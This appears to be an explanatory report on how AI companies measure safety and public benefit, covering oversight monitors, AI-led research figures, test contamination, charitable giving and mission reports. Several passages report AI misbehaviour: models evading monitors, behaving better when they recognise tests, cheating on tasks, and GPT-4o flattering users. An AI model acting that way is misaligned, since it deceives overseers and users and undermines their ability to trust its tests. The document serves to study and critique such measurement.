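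Companies can learn more from events that are less severe but more frequent. If a catastrophe requires a model to attempt something dangerous, a monitor to miss it and other defences to fail, a company can estimate the probability of each step and multiply them. For example, hypothetical probabilities of 10%, 5% and 2% give 0.01%. But this assumes the steps are independent. A model capable of planning a serious attack might also be good at evading the monitor, in which case the true probability would be much higher.

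### Three measures of AI development

Past records would be even less useful if AI began to improve itself faster than people could follow. In September 2026, days after Dario Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three measures that any developer could publish: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to have embedded evaluators monitor such figures.

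Anthropic wants to track AI-led research because people may understand a new model less well if other models did most of the work of building it. It also wants to track oversight because agents now pass dozens of tasks to other agents, as Wheatley (2026) explains in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. The case for tracking compute is that it shows where a developer is putting its effort and is among the easiest inputs to verify, which would matter if companies ever agreed to slow down together.

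IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) gives figures for two Anthropic oversight systems. One examines agents' actions before they happen and can block them. In August 2026 it blocked at least 20,000 decisions, about 0.002% of more than a billion. The other reviews finished work and flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and the 50 or so most urgent go to a human reviewer.

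Publishing the blocking figures is useful, but they leave out the most important number, which is how many dangerous actions the monitor let through. A low blocking rate could mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor missed dangerous actions. Anthropic could estimate the number missed by planting actions it knows to be dangerous and counting how many the monitor stops. If the monitor stopped 80% of the planted actions, and all 20,000 real actions it blocked were dangerous, it would have missed about 5,000 others. This estimate assumes that the planted actions are as hard to spot as the real ones, which would take careful work to achieve.

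The compute figures cover a single week in July 2026. A developer's allocation could differ considerably in a week when it was training a large model, so a quarterly average would be more informative. Anthropic cautions that safety research often needs less compute than training a frontier model, so safety's share of compute does not directly show how much effort the company puts into it. A rising share would be encouraging only if the definition of "safety" had stayed the same.

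### Where the 26% figure comes from

Anthropic's most widely quoted result is that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" is a level on a scale from the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from AI playing no part in a task, through assisting, collaborating and leading, to working entirely alone. Leading means that the AI does most of the task from a general instruction while people supervise. Claude did not reach the top level in any of the work that Anthropic measured.

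The company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude grader assigned the level. The approach resembles one that Ho proposed in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*. (O*NET is the US government's database of what people do in different jobs.)

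The obvious weakness is that Claude graded Claude. Using a separate grader helps, but the two could share misunderstandings about what counts as leading. It isn't clear which way Anthropic would want them to err. A high figure would help sell Claude and support Amodei's case for a slowdown, while a low one would reassure regulators.

The 26% figure also depends on where the grader draws the line between "collaborator" and "leads". Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, so about 64% or more was one level below "leads". If a slightly more generous grader moved a tenth of that work up a level, the figure would rise to about 32%. Part of the large increase since February may likewise come from tasks that moved from just below the line to just above it.

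Written records also overrepresent work that leaves a trace. A researcher who decides over lunch to abandon a project may have made the most important decision of the month without creating a task that could be sampled. Suppose a project has one decision about direction, which a person makes, and nine routine jobs, which Claude leads. Claude led 90% of the tasks, but many researchers would say that the person led the project. Anthropic could address several of these doubts by asking the staff who did the work to grade a random sample without seeing Claude's answers, and publishing how often their grades matched Claude's.

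The share of work that Claude leads also doesn't measure how much research has sped up. If Claude leads a quarter of the tasks but people still have to wait for the rest, research might hardly accelerate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) instead estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving. A small team spent 11 weeks on it, reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that the models were improving on well-defined tasks at roughly twice their previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

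The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 times when other developers' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

Even so, the result matters for the August risk report, in which Anthropic wrote that self-improvement might start to become a concern once the pace of progress had doubled from its level before AI sped it up, and that this had not yet happened. METR's central estimate, less than three months later, is about a doubling. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level, just short of the threshold. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 is too wide to tell with confidence whether Anthropic has crossed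 the threshold, which limits the threshold's usefulness.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested basing limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Developers would agree not to pass a given level until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. In response, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's loss curve. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, values loss as a research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Pretraining loss does not depend on the later stage of training, in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems, so a developer could make a model much more capable at that stage without changing its pretraining loss.

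### When a measure becomes a target

Any of these indicators can become less reliable once people have a reason to improve it, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. Suppose Brightwater pays bonuses according to how many dangerous biology questions its model refuses. Its engineers could train the model to refuse every question that contains the word "virus". The refusal rate would rise to nearly 100%, but the model would also refuse nurses' questions about the flu virus and its vaccines.

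If test material finds its way into a model's training data, which is called contamination, the model can score well on a safety test without having become any safer. As part of its case that Claude Opus 4.6 is safe, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on the model argues that there is little risk from contamination or from Goodhart's law.

Pairing indicators makes this kind of distortion easier to see. If Brightwater also reported how often its model refused harmless biology questions, the trick with "virus" would show up immediately. Outsiders can also keep some test questions secret and replace them regularly, although this makes scores harder to compare from year to year. Murray's proposal that companies keep the same measures for five years therefore needs adjusting. A developer could commit to measuring the same behaviour for that long while letting an outside tester change the questions.

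### Safety scores that mostly measure capability

A safety score can also mislead when nobody is trying to manipulate it. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined in *Safetywashing* whether popular safety tests measured anything apart from how capable a model was. They gave dozens of models ordinary capability tests and used a statistical technique, principal component analysis, to reduce each model's results to one capability score. They then checked how closely each safety test's ranking of the models matched the capability ranking.

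Scores on many of the safety tests closely tracked models' general capabilities. One test checked whether models repeated popular misconceptions. More capable models did better on it because they know more facts, but they were not necessarily more inclined to tell the truth. A company could build a larger model for purely commercial reasons and then present its higher score as progress on safety, which the researchers called "safetywashing". Not all safety tests had this problem, and some dangers, such as knowledge useful for making weapons, grew with capability.

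Later work tried to separate honesty from knowledge. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) first asked a model neutrally to establish what it believed, then pressured it to say something else. A model that did not know the answer could still pass by being consistent, so the test measured honesty rather than knowledge. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

The models in the 2024 study are long obsolete, but its question also applies to Gray Swan's tracker. The models that cheated least there are generally more capable than those that cheated most. Their developers may have trained them better, or they may cheat less because they can complete more of the tasks honestly. Gray Swan could distinguish these explanations by comparing models separately on tasks that all of them can complete honestly and tasks that none of them can. In a benefit report, a company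 could similarly state whether a new model is safer than expected from its capability alone.

Capability has also become harder to measure. Once models get nearly every question right, a test can no longer show which is better or by how much. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) found that the skills needed for AI research are increasing quickly and becoming harder to measure. On a test of whether models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, the later Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and Model 2 scored 62.8%. A reader who saw only the first two scores might have concluded that progress had stopped.

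### Models that recognise tests

Behavioural tests assume that a model acts the same way when nobody is testing it, but a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. Suppose a model would misbehave in 5% of real tasks, but it recognises 80% of test tasks as tests and behaves perfectly in those. If it misbehaved in 5% of the remaining test tasks, testers would report an overall rate of 1%. That rate would fall further if the model became better at recognising tests, even if its behaviour in real tasks did not improve.

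Tests can also make a model look less safe than it would be in real use. In the cyberattacks that Anthropic disclosed, the company had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a faulty setup connected them to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. They might have been more careful if they had believed it. Testers therefore cannot just assume that models behave worse in real use than in tests and add a safety margin.

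One remedy is to make tests more realistic, which Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 addresses together with models' awareness of testing. Testers can also report separate results for runs in which the model showed signs of suspecting a test, though a model may suspect one without showing it. The most direct check is to compare test results with samples of real use. If a model cheats in 1% of tests and 5% of ordinary tasks of the same kind, the company should report both numbers, and its board should rely on the 5% figure.

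## Measuring the benefits an AI company brings

A company that exists to benefit humanity has to show what good it does, as well as avoid harm. AI companies tend to report what their products do for people together with the money or stock they give away, but the two need different evidence. For example, a trial can test whether pupils learn more with a chatbot, and accounts can show whether a charity has received a grant.

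Discounts are partly charitable and partly commercial. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company treats cheaper access for nonprofits and scientific institutions as part of its business, because it has commercial value as well as public benefit. Suppose Brightwater gives charities credits that it would normally sell for $10 million but that cost it $3 million to provide. Its gift is $3 million, or less if some of those charities later become paying customers.

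### Counting users

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, 2025) reported that by July 2025 about 700 million people were using ChatGPT each week and sending about 18 billion messages. Automated classifiers sorted a sample of the messages by purpose, and the share unrelated to work had risen from 53% to 73% in a year.

These figures show that people find the product worth their time, which is some evidence of benefit. But a count of users gives the same weight to someone who learns that a doctor should check a lump and someone who asks for a limerick. It also includes people who use the product to defraud others.

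In the January 2026 edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) found that the ten most common tasks made up 24% of conversations on Claude.ai. Fixing software errors alone made up 6%. The public's hopes for AI are rather different. When Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, 48% put curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's among their top three. Fixing a laboratory's software may help to cure a disease, but usage data can't show how often it does.

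Even among scientists, the most common uses of AI are not always the most valuable. Data analysis accounted for 33.7% of the Claude research sessions described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026), but scientists rated coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results.

The amount of computing a task uses is a poor measure of its value. In the June edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) found that work typical of better-paid occupations generally used more tokens (the units of text a model processes). But conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens as those about statistical assistants' tasks, even though pharmacists earn nearly three times as much. A short answer about a dangerous drug interaction may be worth more than a long statistical report.

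### Time saved

Time saved is a more direct measure of benefit than usage, but companies usually have to estimate it. For *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Anthropic had Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimate how long each task would have taken without help. The average was about 90 minutes, and Claude appeared to cut the time by about 80%. The method misses any time users spend checking or correcting the work after the conversation ends. The savings also depend on how often Claude succeeds, and the January edition of the Economic Index found that Claude's success rate fell as tasks got longer.

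Both omissions can make a large difference. The failure rate and checking time below are invented:

- Someone needs 90 minutes for a task alone and 18 minutes with AI, so the apparent saving is 72 minutes, or 80%.
- One attempt in three fails, and the person then has to do the whole task alone. The average time becomes 18 + (1/3 × 90) = 48 minutes, a saving of 42 minutes.
- Checking takes another 15 minutes each time. The saving is now 27 minutes, or 30%.

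A controlled trial avoids much of this guesswork by measuring similar work with and without AI. The best-known trial in software is METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush, Barnes and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks on large projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

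Those tools are long obsolete, and METR found signs of improvement when it repeated the experiment later in 2025. Developers from the first trial were now about 18% faster with AI, although the margin of error still included no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many developers withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. The more useful a tool becomes, the fewer people will agree to work without it, which makes its benefit harder to measure. The slowdown in the first trial is weak evidence about today's models, but the developers' mistake about their own speed is a good reason not to rely on customer surveys.

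Saving time at work may not benefit the worker. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records of their pay and hours. Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their working time on average, but the paper found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours. The data ended in 2024, so larger effects may have appeared since. Still, a company that reports hours saved should try to find out whether the savings led to higher pay or more free time for workers, profit for their employers, or lower prices for customers.

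*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found a benefit as AI agents spread through the company, which was producing more code per person and closing more sales per representative. It also found a possible harm, as Anthropic was hiring for a smaller share of junior technical positions. The study followed the same employees over time, which is better than comparing keen users with reluctant ones, but people may adopt a new tool just when they have more work to do. By August, agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, and even non-technical staff would have needed half their week to read everything their agents wrote. An indicator based on the volume of output would count all that text as a gain.

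### Tests of economically valuable work

Another approach is to test whether a model can do work that people are paid for. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias, Proehl and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) covers 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, which include legal briefs and nursing care plans. Other experts then compared a model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. In the first results, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in just under half of the comparisons. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing results in which a competitor's model did best. Three months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 won or tied in about 71%.

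GDPval is a much better guide to usefulness than an exam, but it measures what a model can do rather than what happens when people use the model. Its tasks come with clear instructions and the necessary files, while real clients often don't know what they need.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) shows how much worse people can do with a chatbot than the chatbot does alone. In the study, 1,298 people in Britain read descriptions of medical problems and said what might be wrong and what to do. Some used one of three chatbots, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. When given the descriptions directly, the chatbots identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the chatbots identified one in less than 35%, no better than the control group. Many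 chatbot users left out important details or missed the correct suggestion among several. Newer models may ask better questions, but a company would have to repeat the trial with people to know whether the results improve.

### Learning, health and science

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani, Sungu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in Turkey with a real counterpart to Brightwater's imaginary maths tutor. Nearly a thousand high-school pupils took part. One group practised with their textbooks and notes. Another also had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had a tutor version that gave hints designed by teachers and withheld the answers. The ordinary chatbot raised scores on the practice problems by 48%, and the tutor raised them by 127%. All the pupils then sat an exam without AI. Those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% worse than the textbook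 group, while those who had used the tutor scored about the same as the textbook group.

A company that reported only practice scores would have claimed success for both products. Asking the pupils would not have revealed the mistake, because those who used the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less. The harm came partly from the product's design, so a trial of one educational chatbot is poor evidence about another.

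OpenAI took part in a more encouraging study of health care. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness, Adan et al., 2025) covers 39,849 patient visits at 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had a tool that checked their notes and warned them of possible mistakes, and others did not. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. All the clinicians who answered a survey about the tool said it had improved their care.

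The effect on patients was less clear. When the clinics followed up, 3.8% of patients in the AI group did not feel better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Fewer errors should eventually help patients, but most people who visit a primary-care clinic recover anyway, so detecting the benefit might take a much larger study. Until someone does one, OpenAI can fairly report that its AI improved clinical decisions, but not that it improved patients' health.

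Scientific benefits take even longer to appear. Anthropic reports that Claude has designed new protein binders, which are small proteins that attach to a target in the body, as many drugs do. Designing them usually takes a specialist weeks or months per target. But a binder then has to work in the laboratory, in animals, and finally in patients. A company could report how many candidates have reached each stage, as Anthropic does for software flaws. Mathematical results are easier to check because a computer can verify a proof at once, though a correct proof may never affect anyone outside the field.

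Public-health projects sometimes already have a clear outcome to track. With Claude's help, an International Rescue Committee team in Burkina Faso found that more than 6,000 women had come to clinics for prenatal care but only 1,762 had given birth with a health worker present. This finding is an output. If the team acts on it, next year's report could include an outcome, such as whether more women gave birth with a health worker present.

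### Value beyond the price

Many people use chatbots without paying, so revenue leaves out much of what they gain. Economists call the difference between what a product is worth to its users and what they pay for it "consumer surplus". Collis and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy*, estimated it by offering people money to give up generative AI for a month. Users in the United States wanted $98 on average, and the researchers put the number of adult users at 82 million:

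82 million × $98 × 12 months ≈ $96 billion a year

Rounding accounts for the difference from the published total. This method is the best available way to value free products, because it makes people weigh the product against money. But it assumes that people know what is good for them. The Turkish pupils, for example, might have demanded a high price to give up the chatbot that was lowering their exam scores.

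People may also pay for something only because others have it. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, by Bursztyn and colleagues, found this with TikTok. American students wanted $59 on average to leave the app for four weeks, but would have paid $28 for everyone at their university, themselves included, to leave it. AI that writes essays or job applications could be a similar trap. Each applicant would need it because the others use it, and employers would receive polished letters that don't help them choose whom to hire.

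### When heavy use goes with harm

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is probably the clearest case of an AI company being misled by its customers' approval. The update made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but small-scale trials suggested that users liked it, and the company released it. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal.

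*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, tested how chatbot use affects people's wellbeing. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks, and randomly assigned them a text or voice version and a type of conversation. Participants who chose to spend more time with the chatbot tended to be lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end. Because they chose how long to use it, heavy use may have made them lonelier, or loneliness may have led them to use it more. In either case, a company that measured benefit by hours of use would tend to record more benefit for users who were doing worse.

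Individual users' stories can alert a company to effects it had not thought to measure, but they cannot show how common those effects are. Anthropic interviewed users in 159 countries for *What 81,000 people want from AI*. An American freelancer credited Claude with a correct diagnosis after nine years of wrong ones, and a technical support specialist had lost a job because the employer wanted to replace them with AI.

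The survey in the June edition of the Economic Index is more systematic. It links about 9,700 users' answers to their use of Claude, and Anthropic found that those who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their careers. But about 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers. The sample also excluded infrequent users, so it would miss most people who had tried Claude and found it useless.

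### Who gains

A total can rise while most of the gain goes to people who were already well off. The Economic Index measures one part of this, with a ratio called the AI Usage Index:

**AI Usage Index = a country's share of Claude use ÷ its share of the world's working-age population**

A country scores 1 if it uses Claude as much as its population would predict. Denmark scored 2.1 in the January edition. In the September 2025 edition, Singapore scored 4.6 and Nigeria 0.2, a 23-fold difference in use per person. Usage is higher in richer countries, and *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) suggests several reasons, including better internet connections and more office work. Between August and November 2025, Anthropic found no sign that low-use countries were catching up. American states were converging and might reach equal use per person in two to five years, though Anthropic based this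 projection on only three months of data.

The ratio covers one company's product, so a low score could mean people in a country prefer a rival's chatbot. Chatterji and colleagues found that ChatGPT was growing especially fast in low- and middle-income countries. The analysis of income and Claude use also left out countries with fewer than 200 observations, which probably include some of the poorest.

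Even equal use would not guarantee equal benefit. Claude's answers tend to match the education level of the question, so Anthropic suggests that countries with more educated populations may gain more from the same amount of use. In the poorest countries, a larger share of conversations is about coursework, and the Turkish experiment suggests that a product's design may determine whether pupils gain at all from using it. Price matters too, since a $20 monthly subscription takes 0.4% of a $5,000 monthly income but 10% of a $200 one.

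A better measure would report an outcome for each income group. Brightwater could publish the change in test scores separately for pupils in poor and rich schools, each with its own comparison group. If scores rose by one point on average, but by two points in rich schools and not at all in poor ones, the average alone would not show that the tutor was widening the gap.

Outsiders could do more of this work if they had the data. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes studies that three outside groups designed and Anthropic ran on its usage records. The company acknowledges that AI labs' published analyses often answer the labs' own questions instead of outside researchers'.

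### Anthropic's gift of stock

On 18 October 2026 Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises 50% above a set baseline. If the company were worth $1.5 trillion, 5% would be $75 billion. If $1.5 trillion were also the baseline and the company grew to $2.25 trillion, 7% would be about $158 billion.

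The fund could make large donations to nonprofits or pay money directly to particular groups, such as workers who lose their jobs to AI. But Anthropic set it up as a wholly owned company, not as a charity. Anthropic therefore still controls any shares it moves into the fund, and nobody outside benefits until the fund pays out. Anthropic chose this form for its flexibility. It has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations. The drawback for readers is that a company's subsidiary, unlike an American charity, doesn't have to file public tax returns that list its grants. Anthropic could publish the same information voluntarily.

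ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reports that Anthropic says roughly 20% of its shares will go to the "public good". That figure includes the founders' pledge to give away 80% of their wealth and a scheme that matches employees' donations of stock. The founders' pledge is generous, but the money is theirs, so a benefit report should list it separately from what the company gives. The report should also distinguish pledges from payments. Anthropic's Claude Corps, which places fellows with nonprofits, is much smaller but easier to check. Fortune (2026) reported that at least 400 host organisations would each receive $10,000, or $4 million in all, plus free credits.

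### The OpenAI Foundation's wealth and grants

The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, does file a public return. The New York Times obtained its filing for 2025, and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the main figures:

| OpenAI Foundation | 2025 |
|---|---|
| On hand at the start of the year | About $14 million |
| Equity in OpenAI's for-profit company at the end of the year | About $140.2 billion |
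| Rights to further shares at the end of the year | About $26.8 billion |
| Grants awarded during the year | About $41 million, to more than 200 organisations |

The two holdings add up to $167 billion, more than the assets of any other American charity. The grants came to 0.025% of that. Nearly all of them were part of a single $40.5 million round for 208 nonprofits, which the foundation announced in December, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025).

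This comparison is arithmetically correct but unfair. The foundation received its stake on 28 October 2025, only nine weeks before the year ended. It had been small until then, with grants of $7.6 million in 2024, according to the grants database Grantable. The $41 million was over five times that amount, and nearly three times what the foundation had on hand at the start of the year. The Chronicle of Philanthropy points out that much of the foundation's wealth is on paper rather than in cash it can give away.

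The payout rule for private foundations is a fairer standard. American law requires them to pay out roughly 5% of their investment assets each year, and they have until the end of the following year to do it. The OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity, so the rule doesn't apply to it. If it did, the foundation would owe about $8.4 billion for a full year. For the nine weeks in 2025, it would owe about $1.5 billion, due by the end of 2026. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reports that the foundation approved $1 billion in grant commitments over the eight months to December 2026 and had paid out several hundred million dollars. By this standard it is still giving slowly, but the shortfall is far smaller than the 2025 figures suggest.

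The foundation has some good reasons to spend slowly. A new organisation that gave away $8 billion in its first year would probably waste much of it, and if the foundation's shares keep rising, waiting will give it more to spend. However, part of the money is for problems that may be urgent. For example, a grant to protect hospitals from AI-assisted attacks would help much less if it arrived after the attacks. The foundation has committed $25 billion to health research and to reducing the risks of AI, but had not announced how quickly it would spend the money, according to Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025). At $1 billion a year, spending it all would take 25 years.

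A fair measure would cover the OpenAI Foundation's first three to five years. Each year the foundation could report how much it had approved and paid, how much cash it had raised by selling shares, and how these amounts compared with a schedule published in advance. It could sell ordinary shares without losing control of OpenAI because a special class of stock gives it that control. It could also report what earlier grants had achieved, since $40.5 million spent well may do more good than $1 billion spent badly.

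Large holdings also create a conflict of interest. Taylor (2025) announced in *Built to benefit everyone* that the foundation would receive more shares if OpenAI's value reached a certain milestone. Delaying a model for safety reasons could therefore reduce the money available for grants, including grants for AI safety. Orson Aguilar, who leads a coalition of critics, asked whether the foundation was "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". Readers cannot judge the foundation's independence from figures on its grants. A record of the times it overruled the company would be better evidence.

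### The costs a balanced account must carry

A benefit report that covered only the gains would be incomplete, like accounts that list revenue but no expenses. Four social harms are large enough that any major AI developer should address them.

| Cost | Possible indicators | How usable they are |
|---|---|---|
| Lost work | Employment and pay in occupations that use AI heavily | Good for the economy, weak for one company's share |
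| Harm to vulnerable users | Share of conversations with signs of crisis; quality of the model's replies; serious incidents | Usable now, but the company holds the data |
| Energy use | Total electricity, water and emissions | Good |
| Concentration of power | Market share, lobbying, government contracts | Partial |

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records to study lost work. It found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations. Other causes, such as higher interest rates, may explain part of the fall. Measures of exposure alone are weaker evidence of lost work. *The Delegation Divide* (2026) rates how far people could delegate the tasks of different occupations to AI agents, and uses household surveys from countries including Colombia,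 Brazil and Mexico to break down the results by sex, age and informal work. Such ratings can identify groups to watch, but workers whose tasks AI could do may keep their jobs or earn more.

The future could differ sharply from these early figures. In Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, unemployment stays within its historical range even if AI doubles the normal rate of growth, but knowledge workers' wages and job prospects suffer if growth is faster than ever before. A company can't attribute a national fall in employment to its own models, but it can ask a sample of its business customers how many people they employed before and after adopting its products, and publish the answers alongside the hours saved.

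OpenAI has published an indicator of the risk to vulnerable users. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), it estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people a week. The figure doesn't show whether ChatGPT helped or harmed them. Some may have received help they would not otherwise have sought, but lawsuits accuse chatbots of making mental-health crises worse (Fortune, 2026). A better indicator would be the share of these conversations in which independent clinicians judge the reply to be safe, provided that the company also followed up on what happened to some of the users.

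Energy use is the easiest of these downsides to measure because meters record it, but companies can still report it in whichever unit makes them look best. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth et al., 2025) estimates that a typical text prompt to Google's Gemini used 0.24 watt-hours, a thirty-third of what it used a year earlier. But Google's data centres used 27% more electricity in 2024 than in 2023. The figure per prompt also leaves out the energy used to train models. Communities worried about their electricity bills need the total for each site, including training.

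Concentration of power is the hardest to measure. A company can disclose its lobbying expenses and its largest government contracts, and outsiders can estimate its share of the market and of the world's AI chips. These figures don't show how much a government or a hospital system depends on a single developer, or what the few people in charge of a developer could do with its most capable models before anyone else has access to them. One practical test of dependence is how long a major customer would need to switch to another company's model, and whether the customer has ever tried.

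## The mission reports of Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have each promised to publish a yearly report on their progress. Anthropic published its first in October 2026, although Delaware law would have let it send a much shorter statement privately to its stockholders. OpenAI made its promise to California's attorney general in October 2025 and had apparently not published a report by 6 December 2026.

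### Anthropic's five pillars

In its *2026 Public Benefit Report*, Anthropic divides its charter purpose into five goals, which it calls pillars. It defines success for each pillar in one sentence on its website. The table paraphrases those definitions and adds a rough division between what the company can decide and what depends on others.

| Pillar | What success means | Anthropic decides | Others decide |
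|---|---|---|---|
| The technical problems of AI safety are solved | Developers can build and release powerful AI without severe, irreversible harm | Its own research, tests and safeguards | How safe other developers' models are |
| AI safety is a universal practice backstopped by law | Developers everywhere follow safe practices, and regulators enforce them | Its own practices and lobbying | What rivals adopt and legislatures pass |
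| AI strengthens democracy and global stability | Democracies lead in AI and use it to serve the public and promote peace | Whom it sells to, and on what terms | How governments use AI |
| AI expands prosperity and human flourishing | AI brings unprecedented growth that lets everyone pursue a good life | What its models can do | Wages, taxes and public spending |
| AI's benefits are shared by everyone | Benefits and opportunities reach people everywhere | Prices, discounts and gifts | Internet access and schooling |

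Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's co-founder and president, writes in the foreword that the company directly controls outcomes in some areas and needs partners to succeed in others. As the five pillars are defined, Anthropic does not fully control any of them. It has the most control over the first, because it decides how to test and protect its own models, but that pillar's definition covers powerful AI in general, not just Claude.

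The pillars therefore work better as a description of the world Anthropic wants than as a measure of the company's performance. Congress could reject every bill even if Anthropic worked hard on the second pillar, and the economy could boom because of other companies' models even if Anthropic did nothing for the fourth. To judge the company, a reader needs to know which part of each pillar Anthropic considers itself responsible for. For the second, that might be the number of its safety practices that rivals have adopted, with some evidence that they copied them from Anthropic.

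The pillars can also conflict. Companies in democracies cannot slow down much and still keep the lead in AI unless Chinese companies slow down too, but solving the technical problems of safety may take longer than such a race allows. Anthropic could report progress on both goals without explaining how it chose between them. The third pillar is the most disputable reading of "humanity". Many people outside the democracies would not see an American lead as a benefit to them, although Anthropic can argue that everyone would be less safe if authoritarian governments had the most powerful AI. Restrictions on Chinese rivals also benefit Anthropic commercially.

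### What the examples measure

Half of Anthropic's twelve-page assessment of its own progress covers the two safety pillars, but the report's foreword opens with benefits that Daniela Amodei says are already starting to arrive.

| Example | Kind of evidence | Outcome it might lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Claude designed new protein binders | Output | A drug that works in patients |
| The World Health Organization's Africa office writes its Ebola report in under an hour | Output, and a small outcome for its staff | Fewer Ebola cases |
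| Experts compared proposals for vaccine candidates much faster | Output | A vaccine reaches people sooner |
| Dashboards in Burkina Faso revealed a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases | Output | Fewer deaths in the next surge |
| The same dashboards revealed a gap between prenatal visits and attended births | Output | More births with a health worker present |
| Defenders found more than 33,000 serious software flaws | Output | Fewer successful attacks |
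| A worker in Colombia had time to cook with their mother | Outcome for one person | More free time for many people |

All the large numbers measure outputs. The clearest outcomes appear in individual users' stories, such as one about a lawyer in India who had feared Shakespeare's dense prose and began reading *Hamlet*. Anthropic is open about how early some of this work is. Daniela Amodei calls protein design an early step toward a drug and notes that the team in Burkina Faso is still investigating the gap in births.

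Credit for these results also belongs to the International Rescue Committee team that asked Claude for the dashboards and to the clinic staff who filled in the registers used to make them. Claude's contribution is hard to estimate because the team, with only the registers, might have missed the pneumonia spike or found it months later. The team hopes to plan for future surges, so next year Anthropic could report whether the clinics were better prepared for one.

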